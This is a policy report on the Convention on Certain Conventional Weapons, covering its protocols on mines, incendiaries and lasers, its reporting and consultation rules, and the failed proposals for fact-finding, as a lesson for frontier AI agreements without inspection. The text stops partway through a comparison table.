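# Weapons Protocols Without Verification: The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Its 2006 Compliance Mechanism and the Lesson for Frontier AI

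## The convention, its weapons protocols and what verification does

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because of how they injure soldiers or endanger civilians. Fifty-one states negotiated it under United Nations auspices, and it entered into force in December 1983. Its rules cover landmines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, and unexploded munitions left after a war. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons fall under other treaties.

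The CCW has no inspectors. Each government applies the rules to its own forces, files reports, and talks to other governments if they raise a concern. A 2006 decision on compliance added more reporting and consultation but no inspectors. For four decades, states have accepted limits on weapons without an agreed way of checking on one another. Their experience bears on whether states could make a credible agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them) if they cannot or will not accept inspection.

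### A framework and five protocols

The treaty consists of a short framework convention and the protocols annexed to it. The convention sets out when the rules apply, how a state joins or leaves, and how members can add rules, and the protocols contain the rules on weapons. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says the treaty was designed this way for flexibility, so that states can negotiate and add new protocols to it as weapons and conflicts change.

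| Protocol | Adopted | What it does | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, non-detectable fragments | 1980 | Bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays | 121 |
| II, mines, booby-traps and other devices | 1980, amended 1996 | Restricts how armed forces use these devices; the amended version also bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find | 107 (amended), 96 (original) |
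| III, incendiary weapons | 1980 | Bans attacks on civilians with weapons designed to set fires or burn people, and limits their use near civilians | 117 |
| IV, blinding laser weapons | 1995 | Bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| V, explosive remnants of war | 2003 | Makes whoever controls an area responsible for clearing unexploded and abandoned munitions after the fighting | 99 |

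The counts come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, which listed 128 parties to the convention as a whole in March 2025. The total was still 128 in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). "High Contracting Party" is the official term for a member state. This report uses "party" for a member of either the convention or a single protocol.

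Under Article 4 of the treaty, as published in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), a joining state must accept at least two protocols and may accept others later. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. A party can leave on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The original convention covered only wars between states. The parties extended it to civil wars in 2001, but only 88 of the 128 have accepted that amendment, so the parties do not all have the same obligations.

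The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine are all parties to the convention. Iran, North Korea, Syria, Myanmar and Ethiopia are not, and Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed decades ago without ratifying. The loose terms probably help explain why the large military powers joined. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, last reviewed in 2017, lists China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States as parties to the amended mines protocol. All six had refused to join the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines outright.

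### Decisions by consensus

The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, where they can amend the convention or adopt new protocols. They decide by consensus, more by habit than by written rule. Article 8 allows a majority of the parties, if it includes at least eighteen, to call a conference, but does not specify how the conference then makes decisions. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refer back to Article 8. The closest thing to a written rule is in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), which records a statement by the president of the 2001 conference that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a vote.

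Consensus means that no state formally objects. Two UN disarmament officials, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that it is weaker than unanimity, because a state can let a text pass while disliking parts of it and recording its reservations. They find that the practice has drawn a wide range of states into the CCW, including militarily significant ones, but has made substantive progress difficult.

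The Review Conference of November 2026, which dealt with autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human control, showed both effects. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, by his account, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group and relies partly on corridor reports, but his account of the outcome matches the news coverage. The parties gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the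 UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that a binding treaty was still possible.

Any proposal to give the CCW inspectors would also need consensus, so the party with most to fear from an inspection could block it for everyone. States can negotiate outside the CCW instead. Norway and others left the CCW process in 2007 to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which they adopted the following year. The drawback, as the Ottawa Convention had already shown, is that some of the states that matter most stay out.

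### Rules on use and rules on possession

A weapons treaty can ban using a weapon or having one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already banned those four activities for biological weapons.

The CCW is closer to the 1925 model. Its preamble expresses hope for an end to the production and stockpiling of the weapons concerned, but the protocols mostly govern what armed forces do in war. Protocol IV and Amended Protocol II (the 1996 version of the mines rules) also ban certain transfers. The Arms Control Association points out that a party to Protocol IV may still develop and stockpile blinding lasers.

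Whether a treaty bans possession or restricts use determines what inspectors can check. Under a ban on possession, they can visit factories and depots in peacetime, and a single forbidden item proves a breach. Under a rule on use, a depot full of incendiary bombs proves nothing, because the bombs are lawful until someone drops them where the rule forbids it. Mines are a partial exception, since Amended Protocol II sets technical standards that an inspector could test in storage. But the protocol permits older types without self-destruct mechanisms inside fenced and monitored areas, so finding one in a warehouse would not prove a breach.

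Breaches of a use rule happen in wartime, at places nobody can name in advance, and whether an act is a breach often depends on the circumstances. Amended Protocol II forbids laying mines where the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An investigator with a crater and some fragments can usually identify the weapon. Judging whether the expected harm was excessive requires knowing what the commander knew and wanted, and that information is in the accused army's files.

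The use of these weapons is hard to hide from outsiders, though, because people see the fires, doctors treat the burns, and mines stay in the ground for years. A secret stockpile, by contrast, may leave no trace that anyone outside the government can find.

### Ways of checking, from the least revealing to the most

Verification means that someone other than the state concerned checks whether that state keeps its obligations, using agreed rights of access or data. Most of what the CCW provides falls short of this.

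**National implementation** means that a state writes the rules into its law and military manuals, trains its troops, and reviews the weapons it buys. Article 6 of the CCW obliges parties to include the convention in military instruction. Outsiders learn about these measures only if the government chooses to publish them.

With **reporting**, the state gives the other parties an account of what it has done and chooses what to include. They can compare the report with what they know from other sources, and they can learn a little from a missing or empty one, but they have no right to see the underlying evidence.

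**Consultation** lets other parties choose the questions. A consultation clause commits a state to discuss their concerns, but not to admit investigators or accept a finding. It can reveal more than a report, because an evasive answer to a pointed question is informative. But it works only if the parties get to ask their questions. Anews reported that procedural disputes at the November 2026 conference prevented any review of how states implement the convention, to Nakamitsu's regret.

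The Arms Control Association's summary says the CCW has no verification, no enforcement and no formal process for resolving compliance concerns. The summary is right about verification but too sweeping about process, because Amended Protocol II and Protocol V each have articles on consultation and compliance, and the 2006 decision extended consultation to the whole convention.

**Fact-finding** is an investigation of one suspected breach, started by a complaint. Outside investigators collect their own evidence from the site, debris and witnesses. If the accused state is allowed to refuse them entry, they have to rely on refugees' testimony and satellite pictures, and the state can dismiss their findings as hearsay.

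In **routine inspection**, inspectors regularly visit declared sites and compare what they find with the state's declarations, without anyone having to allege a violation. They therefore learn about compliant states as well as violators. Routine inspection reveals more to outsiders than any other method, including military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty, and governments that intend to comply may resist it for that reason alone.

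Journalists, aid workers and foreign intelligence services also uncover information, though they have no agreed rights of access. Their work does not count as verification, but it can have some of the same effect.

### When a secret breach pays

What verification adds to a rule fits into one inequality. Let G be the gain that a government expects from breaking the rule in secret, p the chance that others detect the breach, and C the cost to the government if they do. The breach pays when

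G > p × C

Suppose the gain from a breach, G, is 10 and the loss if it is detected, C, is 40 in the same unit. If the chance of detection, p, is 10%, the expected loss from detection is 4, leaving the government with an expected net gain of 6. If p is 40%, the expected loss from detection is 16, leaving it with an expected net loss of 6. The government breaks even when p is 10/40, so it expects to gain from a breach if p is below 25%.

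This version assumes that a state caught cheating keeps what it gained. If exposure also wipes out the gain, the condition becomes (1 − p) × G > p × C, and the break-even point drops to 10/50, or 20%, so cheating is worthwhile over a slightly smaller range of p.

Inspection mainly raises p, the chance of detection. If foreign intelligence has a 5% chance of finding a hidden stockpile and the penalty for being caught, C, is 40, the expected penalty is 2, against a gain of 10. Inspectors who raise the chance to 50% raise the expected penalty to 20, and the stockpile is no longer worth the risk. They may also raise C, since governments that would dismiss a rival's accusation may feel obliged to act on a neutral finding.

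Even certain detection fails to deter when C is smaller than G, because p cannot exceed 1. A government that drops incendiary bombs on a town in front of cameras has already accepted a p close to 1. More observers would change its calculation very little, unless they changed what other states were prepared to do about it. Detection in the inequality has to mean that other states are sure enough to act, and an army can sometimes escape C by denying what everyone has seen. For rules on how weapons are used, fact-finding might help by establishing what is already known.

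The inequality is a simplification that misses some of the reasons why states keep or break rules. One is honest error, as when a factory delivers mines whose self-destruct mechanism fails too often or a pilot works from an old map. Nobody weighed G against anything in these cases, so a higher p has no deterrent effect. It helps if someone notices the error and tells the government, and a report or a consultation may work as well as an inspection for this.

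Domestic law is another reason to comply. Where a state has written the rule into its criminal law, a soldier who breaks it risks a court-martial even if no other country finds out, and military lawyers can block an unlawful purchase before there is a violation to detect. Reputation is a further reason, and C already includes the part of it that exposure damages. But suspicion can harm a state even without proof, and a government that wants others to accept its next proposal has a reason to keep its existing agreements even when nobody is checking.

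The inequality also describes only the state that might cheat. Its rivals care about what they would lose if a breach stayed hidden, and that varies widely between weapons. A few concealed blinding lasers would hardly decide a war, but concealed nuclear warheads might. The Netherlands, a party to the CCW, cast the only vote against the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, and its explanation of vote, reprinted by Ebo and Prizeman, gives inadequate verification as one reason. It also cited its NATO obligations, which would probably have been enough alone, so the case proves little about how much verification mattered. Still, the two positions are consistent, because a state can reasonably do without inspectors for incendiary bombs and insist on them for nuclear warheads.

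In terms of the inequality, rules can hold without verification if a forbidden weapon offers little that lawful ones do not, so that G is small. They can also hold if breaches come to light without inspectors, or if an enemy's retaliation, a domestic court or the loss of allies makes C large enough to outweigh a low p. Each condition can be tested against decades of practice on mines, incendiary weapons and lasers. An agreement on frontier AI without inspectors would need at least one of them to be true of training and running AI models, which happens in peacetime, inside buildings and mostly out of sight.

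## What the mine, incendiary and laser protocols require in place of inspection

Amended Protocol II, on mines, goes furthest in requiring governments to pass laws, train soldiers, send reports and discuss one another's conduct. It has an article on meetings and reports, an article on compliance, and a technical annex with numerical standards. The incendiary weapons protocol has no such provisions, and the laser protocol has one sentence on training.

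The amended mines protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. Article numbers here refer to the ICRC's published treaty texts.

### Yearly meetings and reports on mines

Under Article 13, the parties to the mines protocol meet every year to review how the protocol is working, consider matters arising from national reports, prepare for Review Conferences and discuss technology that could protect civilians from mines. The article gives the conference no power to declare a state in breach or to send anyone to inspect a minefield.

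Before each conference, every party must send a report to the UN Secretary-General. He acts as the treaty's depositary, or keeper of its official records, and circulates the reports to the other parties. They are to deal with "any of the following matters":

- what the state has done to make the protocol known to its armed forces and its civilians
- mine clearance and rehabilitation programmes
- steps taken to meet the protocol's technical requirements
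- legislation related to the protocol
- international exchange of technical information, and cooperation on clearance and technical assistance
- other relevant matters

The words "any of" weaken the reporting duty. A government that described only its demining programme could reasonably claim to have complied. None of the specific headings covers how many mines a state holds, where it has laid them, who has bought them or whether another state has accused it of a breach. A government may report these under "other relevant matters" but need not. The heading on technical requirements comes closest to covering compliance, but a state can report under it without supplying test results.

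The parties report on standard forms. Forms A to F cover the six headings, and form G covers what they contribute to a UN database on mine clearance. UN documents from the November 2025 conference show that 68 of the 107 parties had sent a report, and that a state can keep all or part of its report from the other parties. South Korea, the Maldives and Mauritius withheld their entire reports, Cabo Verde released only the form on dissemination, and Iraq withheld the form on mine clearance. This is hard to reconcile with Article 13, under which the Secretary-General "shall circulate" the reports to all parties.

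The 2025 conference consisted of a single meeting, which the parties held without an agenda or rules of procedure because they could not agree on either. They still adopted an appeal for other states to join, in which they said they had reviewed the protocol's operation and considered the national reports. That claim may be fair, since a group of government experts had met for two days in September with those subjects on its programme.

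### Laws, penalties and consultation

Article 14, headed "Compliance", has four paragraphs, three of which concern what a state does at home. The state must take all appropriate steps, including legislation, to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under its control. This duty covers armed groups as well as its own soldiers. The state must also ensure that courts can punish certain offenders, and it must have its armed forces issue instructions and operating procedures and train personnel according to their duties.

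The clause on punishment covers only people who, in connection with an armed conflict and contrary to the protocol, "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians". It does not cover an officer who orders an unmarked minefield that nobody walks into, though the general duty to suppress violations still covers his conduct.

The United States and Israel narrowed the clause further when they joined. Their declarations, reproduced in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, limit punishment to someone who intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, and who knew or should have known both that the victim was a civilian and that the protocol prohibited the act. Lawyers often read "wilfully" as including recklessness, which is the more likely fault in a person who lays mines and moves on. The two governments also refuse to let any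 international tribunal try their citizens under the protocol. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations explains in *Amended Mines Protocol* (1999) that it wanted to remove the risk of others "second guessing" soldiers after the event.

Domestic penalties do little when the government itself gave the order, because that government also controls the prosecutors.

Under the fourth paragraph of Article 14, the parties undertake to consult and cooperate to resolve problems of interpretation and application, whether bilaterally, through the Secretary-General or through "other appropriate international procedures". The clause sets no deadline for a reply and names no body to settle disagreements. Two states could use it to arrange an inspection or an arbitration, but only if both agreed. When President Clinton sent the protocol to the Senate, he conceded in the White House's *Protocols to the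 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997) that the protocol's verification and compliance provisions were weaker than his negotiators had proposed.

Other articles cover outsiders' work in mined areas, but only when the state agrees to it. When a government asks the UN for help with clearance under Article 11, the Secretary-General may assess the situation and report on it to the other parties. Article 12 mentions UN fact-finding missions only to protect them from mines. The party controlling an area must tell the mission of a safe route or, so far as is necessary and feasible, clear a lane for it. This duty applies only if the state where the mission works has consented to its presence. The mission must also keep secret whatever a government tells it in confidence.

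### Maps of minefields

Article 9 and the annex oblige armies to keep records of the mines they lay. For mines laid by hand or by vehicle, the record must locate the minefield from at least two reference points and give its size and perimeter. It must also give the type and number of mines, how and when the army laid them, the type of fuse, the mines' lifetime and any device meant to stop people from disturbing them. Where feasible, it must show the position of every mine, except in fields laid in rows. For mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the record need only estimate the area and give the number and types of mines, the time of laying and the self-destruction period.

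An army must keep these records somewhere safe and, once active hostilities end, use them to protect civilians. It must also give the other side and the Secretary-General its records for areas it no longer controls. While either army still occupies part of the other's territory, each may withhold this information for security reasons, but must hand it over when those reasons lapse.

Minefield records are meant to help deminers, but they can also expose a breach. A former enemy who takes back a field and has the map can see whether the mines match it and whether the ones that should have self-destructed did. That check comes after the war, and nobody outside the two armies and the UN has a right to the map.

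The duties on records and clearance begin when active hostilities end, which can be very late. South Korea has declared that, for the purposes of these duties, active hostilities end only when a peace regime replaces the 1953 armistice on the Korean peninsula. By that reading, neither duty has begun there.

Mines made after the protocol entered into force must also be labeled with the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. A deminer can tell from the label who made a mine, but not who laid it, because armies buy and capture one another's mines.

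### The technical annex and what a test would involve

Most of the mines protocol turns on a commander's judgement, but the technical annex contains standards that a laboratory could measure.

One standard requires anti-personnel mines to return a signal on commonly available mine detectors equivalent to that of at least 8 grammes of iron in a single lump. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the US Department of Defense had determined that 8 grammes would stand out against background noise on an ordinary metal detector. The committee named China among the countries that had produced or deployed large numbers of plastic mines with too little metal to detect. Mines made after 1 January 1997 must have the detectable material built in. An army may attach it to older mines before laying them, provided that it does not come off easily.

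A tester could bury a mine near an 8-gramme piece of iron and pass a detector over both. The result would depend on the depth, the soil and the detector, and the annex fixes none of these. Russia has declared that it understands "commonly available" equipment to mean equipment available in Russia that meets the annex's requirements.

Another standard limits how long anti-personnel mines stay dangerous. It applies to all remotely delivered mines, meaning those dropped by aircraft or fired by artillery, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. Each mine needs a mechanism that blows it up after a set time and a backup that makes it inoperable, usually a battery that runs flat. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

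Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them arm. After 30 days at least 9,000 must have blown up, so as many as 1,000 may remain on the ground, some or all still able to kill. After 120 days no more than one thousandth of the original mines, or 10, may still work. Up to 990 others could remain with flat batteries. They should no longer go off when someone steps on them, but they contain explosive and somebody has to remove them. The Senate committee estimated that mines without these mechanisms typically remain active for about thirty years, so nearly all of 10,000 of them would still be dangerous after four months.

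The two limits fit together in a simple way. Let s be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and d the share of those failures in which the backup fails too. The annex requires

s ≤ 0.10 and s × d ≤ 0.001

A manufacturer whose self-destruct mechanism fails 10% of the time needs a backup that fails in no more than 1% of those cases. If the mechanism fails only 1% of the time, a backup with a 10% failure rate is enough.

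An inspector could check the 30-day limit with 29 randomly chosen mines. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance that all 29 would self-destruct on time would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5%, so 29 successes would be fair evidence that a batch met the standard. The 120-day limit is much harder to check directly. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, an inspector would have to test about 3,000 mines for four months without a single failure.

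The Senate committee reported a larger test, in which only one of 32,000 US mines missed its self-destruct time, by an hour. That sample is large enough to support the claim that the mines meet both limits. But the US government ran the test, and the protocol gives no other party a right to repeat it.

A minority on the committee thought it would be "virtually impossible" to check mines after an army had used them, because aircraft scatter them in large numbers over wide areas. That is probably right about a battlefield, but it is less convincing for a factory or depot, where inspectors could pick mines at random and set them off under supervision. The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves, since a government could otherwise hand over its best batch. The annex does not provide for sampling, name a laboratory or require states to publish their test results.

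The wording would make a breach harder to establish in any case. Mines must be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, so too many surviving mines in a field would be evidence of a breach but might also reflect bad storage or an unlucky batch.

These numbers do not apply to anti-vehicle mines. Remotely delivered ones need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible". A United Nations paper from talks in 2006 still described detectability and active life as the most controversial issues for these mines.

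### Deferral and national readings of the rules

A state unable to bring its older mines up to standard at once could defer compliance for up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force, so the last deferrals ran out in December 2007. The state only had to declare the deferral on joining, without giving reasons or saying how many mines were involved.

Six states did so: China, Pakistan and Russia for both standards, Latvia for detectability, and Belarus and Ukraine for self-destruction and self-deactivation. In the meantime they had to minimise their use of the old mines as far as feasible, and they could not transfer any mine whose use the protocol would prohibit. Scattered mines had to meet only one of the two requirements, self-destruction or self-deactivation. In the example above, an army relying on self-destruction alone could have left 1,000 working mines on the ground after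 four months instead of 10.

The senators believed that mines without metal offered no military advantage. If they were right, a state would gain almost nothing by breaking the detectability rule, and the rule would hardly need enforcing. The cost of refitting old stocks is enough to explain why three large holders of mines wanted nine more years to comply, so their request doesn't show that the senators were wrong.

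No clause requires a state to show that it met the deadline. Latvia notified the Secretary-General that its deferral had ended in July 2007. The United Nations record of declarations contains no such notice from the other five, although they may have mentioned it in their annual reports.

The protocol has no body to interpret it, so states have interpreted some of its provisions themselves. Russia considers that, where armed intruders repeatedly try to cross, the state border line can serve as part of the marking that Article 5 requires around older hand-laid mines. The United States considers it acceptable to keep civilians away from Claymore mines, which fire fragments in one direction, by watching the likely approaches. Other parties can object to these readings or raise them in consultations, but nobody has the authority under the protocol to reject them.

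Hungary declined the nine-year deferral and announced that it would destroy all its anti-personnel mines by the end of 2000. Until then it intended to store the remaining mines in one facility so that international monitors could inspect them more easily. The protocol did not provide for monitors, so this was a voluntary offer by a government that was already giving up the weapon.

### Incendiary weapons

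Protocol III has two articles. Article 1 contains definitions, and Article 2 forbids armies to attack civilians with incendiary weapons or to drop these weapons from the air on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. They may use ground-launched ones against such a target only if it is clearly separated from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions. Article 2 also protects forests and other plant cover, unless an enemy is using them for concealment or they are themselves military targets.

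The text contains no clause on national laws, punishment, reports, meetings or consultation. The only support for compliance is the framework convention's general duty of military instruction.

Protocol III's lack of compliance rules is a problem because its definition of an incendiary weapon is open to argument. The definition covers only weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, and it excludes smoke, illumination and tracer rounds whose burning effects are incidental. An army that fires white phosphorus, which burns on contact with air, can say that the shell was a smoke round. Checking that claim might require the manufacturer's design papers, and the protocol gives other states no procedure for requesting them.

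The Clinton administration proposed a condition for American ratification that also leaves much of the judging to the attacking state. Under the condition, set out in White House documents of 1997, the United States would reserve a right to use incendiaries against military targets among civilians "where it is judged" that alternatives would cause more casualties and damage. The State Department gave the reasonable example of a store of biological agents, which explosives might spread over the surrounding population but fire would destroy.

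Protocol III has no conference of its own, so states must raise their concerns about it at the general meetings of the CCW, where they compete with everything else on the agenda. Human Rights Watch's *Assessing the Problem* (2021) urged the parties to put the protocol on the agenda of that year's Review Conference. *Incendiary Weapons Recent Developments and Use*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, reports that twenty-four states, the European Union and the ICRC spoke about incendiary weapons at that conference and at a meeting in November 2022. Almost all of these states were still requesting time to discuss the subject. The mines protocol, by contrast, guarantees a yearly meeting under Article 13, even if the parties make little use of it.

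### Blinding lasers and explosive remnants

Protocol IV has four short articles. Article 1 bans the use and transfer only of lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses, and it does not prohibit production or storage. Outsiders can still look for violations of the transfer ban in peacetime, because a sale involves a second party, who may disclose it.

Article 2 of the laser protocol says parties using permitted lasers must take all feasible precautions against blinding people permanently, including training their armed forces. The protocol gives states no other instruction on how to carry out their duties. Like Protocol III, it has no provision for reports, meetings, consultation or punishment.

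Injuries would seldom prove a violation of the laser protocol. Article 3 exempts blindness that results incidentally from legitimate military uses of lasers, including against optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of vision to below 20/200, measured with both eyes, so a soldier who lost the sight of one eye would not meet the definition. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from a chart to read what someone with normal sight reads from 200. An investigator would need the weapon or its plans to establish what its designers intended.

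Clinton told the Senate that American forces did not need blinding lasers and described them as "potential weapons of the future". On his account, the United States was giving up a weapon it had no plans to use, so it had little incentive to cheat.

Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, requires parties to issue military instructions, train personnel and consult one another about problems, but has no clause on criminal penalties. Its parties hold a conference when a majority, and at least eighteen, agree. These conferences consider national implementation, including yearly reports.

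The table lists what each protocol's own text requires. It leaves out the convention's general duty of military instruction, which covers all five protocols, and the 2006 decision on compliance.

| Protocol | National law | Training | Reports | Meetings | Consultation | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, non-detectable fragments | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Amended II, mines | Legislation and criminal penalties | Instructions, procedures and training | Yearly, on any of six matters | Yearly | Duty to consult | None |
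| III, incendiary weapons | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| IV, blinding lasers | None | Training as a precaution against blinding | None | None | None | None |
| V, explosive remnants | None | Instructions, procedures and training | Conferences consider yearly reports | When a majority, and at least 18, agree | Duty to consult | None |

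## The dispute over fact-finding, 1978 to 2006

None of the five protocols lets outsiders investigate a suspected breach, although governments proposed such a power several times. They discussed it while negotiating the original convention between 1978 and 1980, while revising the mines protocol in 1995 and 1996, and from late 2000 until 2005. The proposals differed over who could start an inquiry, who would carry it out and what other states could do with the result. Governments that resisted these proposals usually still wanted some action on compliance. They preferred to extend the mines protocol's reports and consultations to the whole convention, and the 2006 decision came much closer to their position.

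### Early proposals

In 1980 a group of countries presented the UN General Assembly with a draft article on a committee of experts. *Working Paper on Compliance* (2002) compares the draft article's terms with those of later proposals. The paper came from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, in which the parties' diplomats and military specialists prepared decisions between conferences.

Under the 1980 draft, each party would have named one expert to a committee. Any party could have asked the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, for an inquiry into a compliance concern, and he would have had a month to convene the committee. The experts could collect evidence and request information from governments, international organisations and individuals. Their report would go to the parties to the conflict and to the Secretary-General, who would distribute it. If the experts could not agree on a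 common text, they could submit differing views.

With one expert per party, the committee would have had a hundred members by 2005, which probably explains why the draft let it form sub-groups. Governments would also have nominated the members, who might have found it hard to sign a report against an ally.

A 2004 discussion paper by the chair of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts records that an early proposal for a committee of this kind failed to win consensus. The parties returned to the idea of a compliance mechanism at the First Review Conference of 1995–96, where they considered three options. One was a commission of the parties that would meet periodically in Geneva to examine annual reports on how states were applying the convention. It could have begun work without a complaint, but its members would have been governments reviewing what other governments chose to report. The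 yearly conferences the parties created for the mines protocol do much the same.

### The American inspection plan

The United States submitted the most intrusive proposal, its *Compliance annex* (2000), five weeks before Clinton left office. It would have given Amended Protocol II an annex that each party could accept or decline.

Under the American plan, as the 2002 working paper describes it, any party could ask the depositary, with adequate justification, to call a Compliance Meeting. The parties would gather in New York within four weeks, and the accused state could submit its views beforehand. An inquiry would go ahead unless two thirds of the states present and voting decided that the information did not justify it. Experts would collect facts on site unless two thirds decided that the written material was enough.

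If 60 states voted, stopping an inquiry would therefore take 40 votes, and a complainant with 20 supporters could keep it going. Under the CCW's consensus practice, the accused state could have stopped it by itself.

The depositary would choose ten experts from a standing panel, excluding nationals of the states directly concerned, and give the host state 72 hours' notice. The team could stay for up to two weeks, with no more than one week at any site, and would report a week after leaving. The Compliance Meeting could then ask the state responsible for a violation to put it right, consider measures to encourage compliance, or refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council's five permanent members could have used their vetoes to protect themselves or their allies.

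With three days' notice, a state could empty a depot but not clear a minefield. The plan was therefore better suited to checking mines in the ground, which the protocol mainly regulates, than mines in storage.

The host state could make whatever arrangements it considered necessary to shield sensitive equipment and areas unconnected with the inspection, to honour constitutional rules on property and searches, and to protect "the conduct of actual military operations". The last exception might have made much of the plan ineffective. Armies lay mines during military operations, so a government could have kept the experts away from a suspect minefield for as long as its troops were fighting nearby.

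The plan was consistent with the Senate's objection to outsiders second-guessing American soldiers, because the senators were worried about the prosecution of individuals and the annex dealt only with findings about states. The annex would also have been optional.

### South Africa and the European Union

In 2001 South Africa proposed copying the mines protocol's rules on meetings, reports and compliance into the convention as new Articles 7 bis and 7 ter. The parties would hold a conference a year after the change took effect and further conferences by agreement. They would report on military training, legislation and technical cooperation, and consult one another about problems. The proposal did not provide for any inquiry by investigators who could make findings.

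The proposal would still have changed a good deal for the protocols without compliance rules of their own. Article 7 ter would have required governments to punish anyone who wilfully killed civilians in an armed conflict in violation of any protocol, such as a pilot who deliberately dropped incendiary bombs on a village.

In the same year, the European Union proposed a mechanism with two levels. It rested on the presumption that states comply and would give them more frequent occasions for dialogue. If consultation did not clear up a sufficiently serious matter, the parties would move on to fact-finding. The EU offered two models for this, the 1980 committee and the International Fact-Finding Commission under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims.

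States choose the commission's fifteen members for their moral standing and impartiality. The commission acts only for states that have recognised its authority, and any of them can ask it to investigate an alleged serious violation. It invites the parties to present evidence, can carry out inspections, and sends its report only to the states concerned unless they want others to see it. Under the 1980 draft, by contrast, the depositary would have distributed the report.

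The choice between these models matters for deterrence. A confidential finding may persuade a government to discipline a unit or change its orders, but it gives other countries no grounds for penalizing that government, because they do not know what the investigators found.

The European Union's *Compliance in the CCW context* (2003) favoured a committee of experts to establish matters of fact. It left the parties to decide whether the committee should only inquire into facts, whether the accused state would have to agree to an investigation, and who should receive the findings. The American plan had already answered all three questions in 2000.

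### A committee without inspectors

By October 2004 the European Union had a more detailed design, which no longer included inspections. *Ideas and Suggestions regarding a Possible Compliance Mechanism* (2004) proposed a committee of about ten legal and technical experts. The parties would nominate and elect the experts, who would serve in a personal capacity and meet only when they had a case to consider.

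A case could begin with a party reporting that it was unable to keep its own obligations despite its best efforts, or with one or more parties raising doubts about another's compliance. Parties raising doubts would first have to inform the state concerned and try to settle the matter with it. The committee could reject complaints that were trivial, plainly unfounded or anonymous. The accused state could reply and call on any experts it chose.

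Other parties could watch the committee's meetings without intervening, but the members would draft their recommendations in private. They would aim for consensus and, if that failed, decide by a two-thirds majority, or seven votes if all ten took part. They could recommend advice, practical assistance, an action plan with deadlines or a formal statement of concern. They could also propose inviting the state to explain to the other parties how it would return to compliance. The yearly Meeting of States Parties would make the final decision and could ignore the committee's recommendation.

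The design resembles the compliance procedures of environmental treaties, whose targets countries often miss because they lack money or expertise. It suits a government whose factory cannot make reliable self-destruct mechanisms, but it works much less well for one that has deliberately burned a town, because technical assistance is irrelevant to a deliberate violation.

In September 2004 the chair of the expert group, Ambassador Gordan Markotić of Croatia, sent every party a survey on how well the mines protocol's compliance rules were working. He then tried to combine the South African and European ideas. His draft in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Compliance* (2005) included nearly all of South Africa's Articles 7 bis and 7 ter and added an Article 7 quater on a Compliance Committee for states that chose to recognise it.

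A state would recognise the committee "ipso facto and without special agreement" in relation to any other state that had done the same, wording that matches the optional clause of the International Court of Justice. The committee would come into being once twenty parties had accepted it. The accepting parties would elect its members by secret ballot and pay for it. It could receive self-reports and complaints, and "inquire into any facts alleged to be a grave breach" of the convention or its protocols.

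The draft gave the committee a role that resembled fact-finding but no right to enter a country. It was to decide on the information made available to it, and to explain itself if it could not obtain enough evidence. It could refer a serious case to a meeting of the accepting parties, which could choose measures. Calling such a meeting for a particular case required the agreement of a majority and of at least eighteen parties. If only accepting parties counted, three of the first twenty could have blocked a meeting by withholding their agreement.

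The requirement that both accuser and accused accept the committee would have kept most disputes out of its reach. Among 100 parties there are 9,900 (100 × 99) possible pairs of accuser and accused. If twenty parties had accepted the committee, it could have heard complaints in 380 (20 × 19) of those pairs, just under 4%. Fifty acceptances would have raised the share to about 25%. The states that accepted would also probably have been those with the least to hide.

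| Proposal | Who could start an inquiry | Who would carry it out | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft article, 1980 | Any party | Committee with one expert per party | Report that the depositary distributes |
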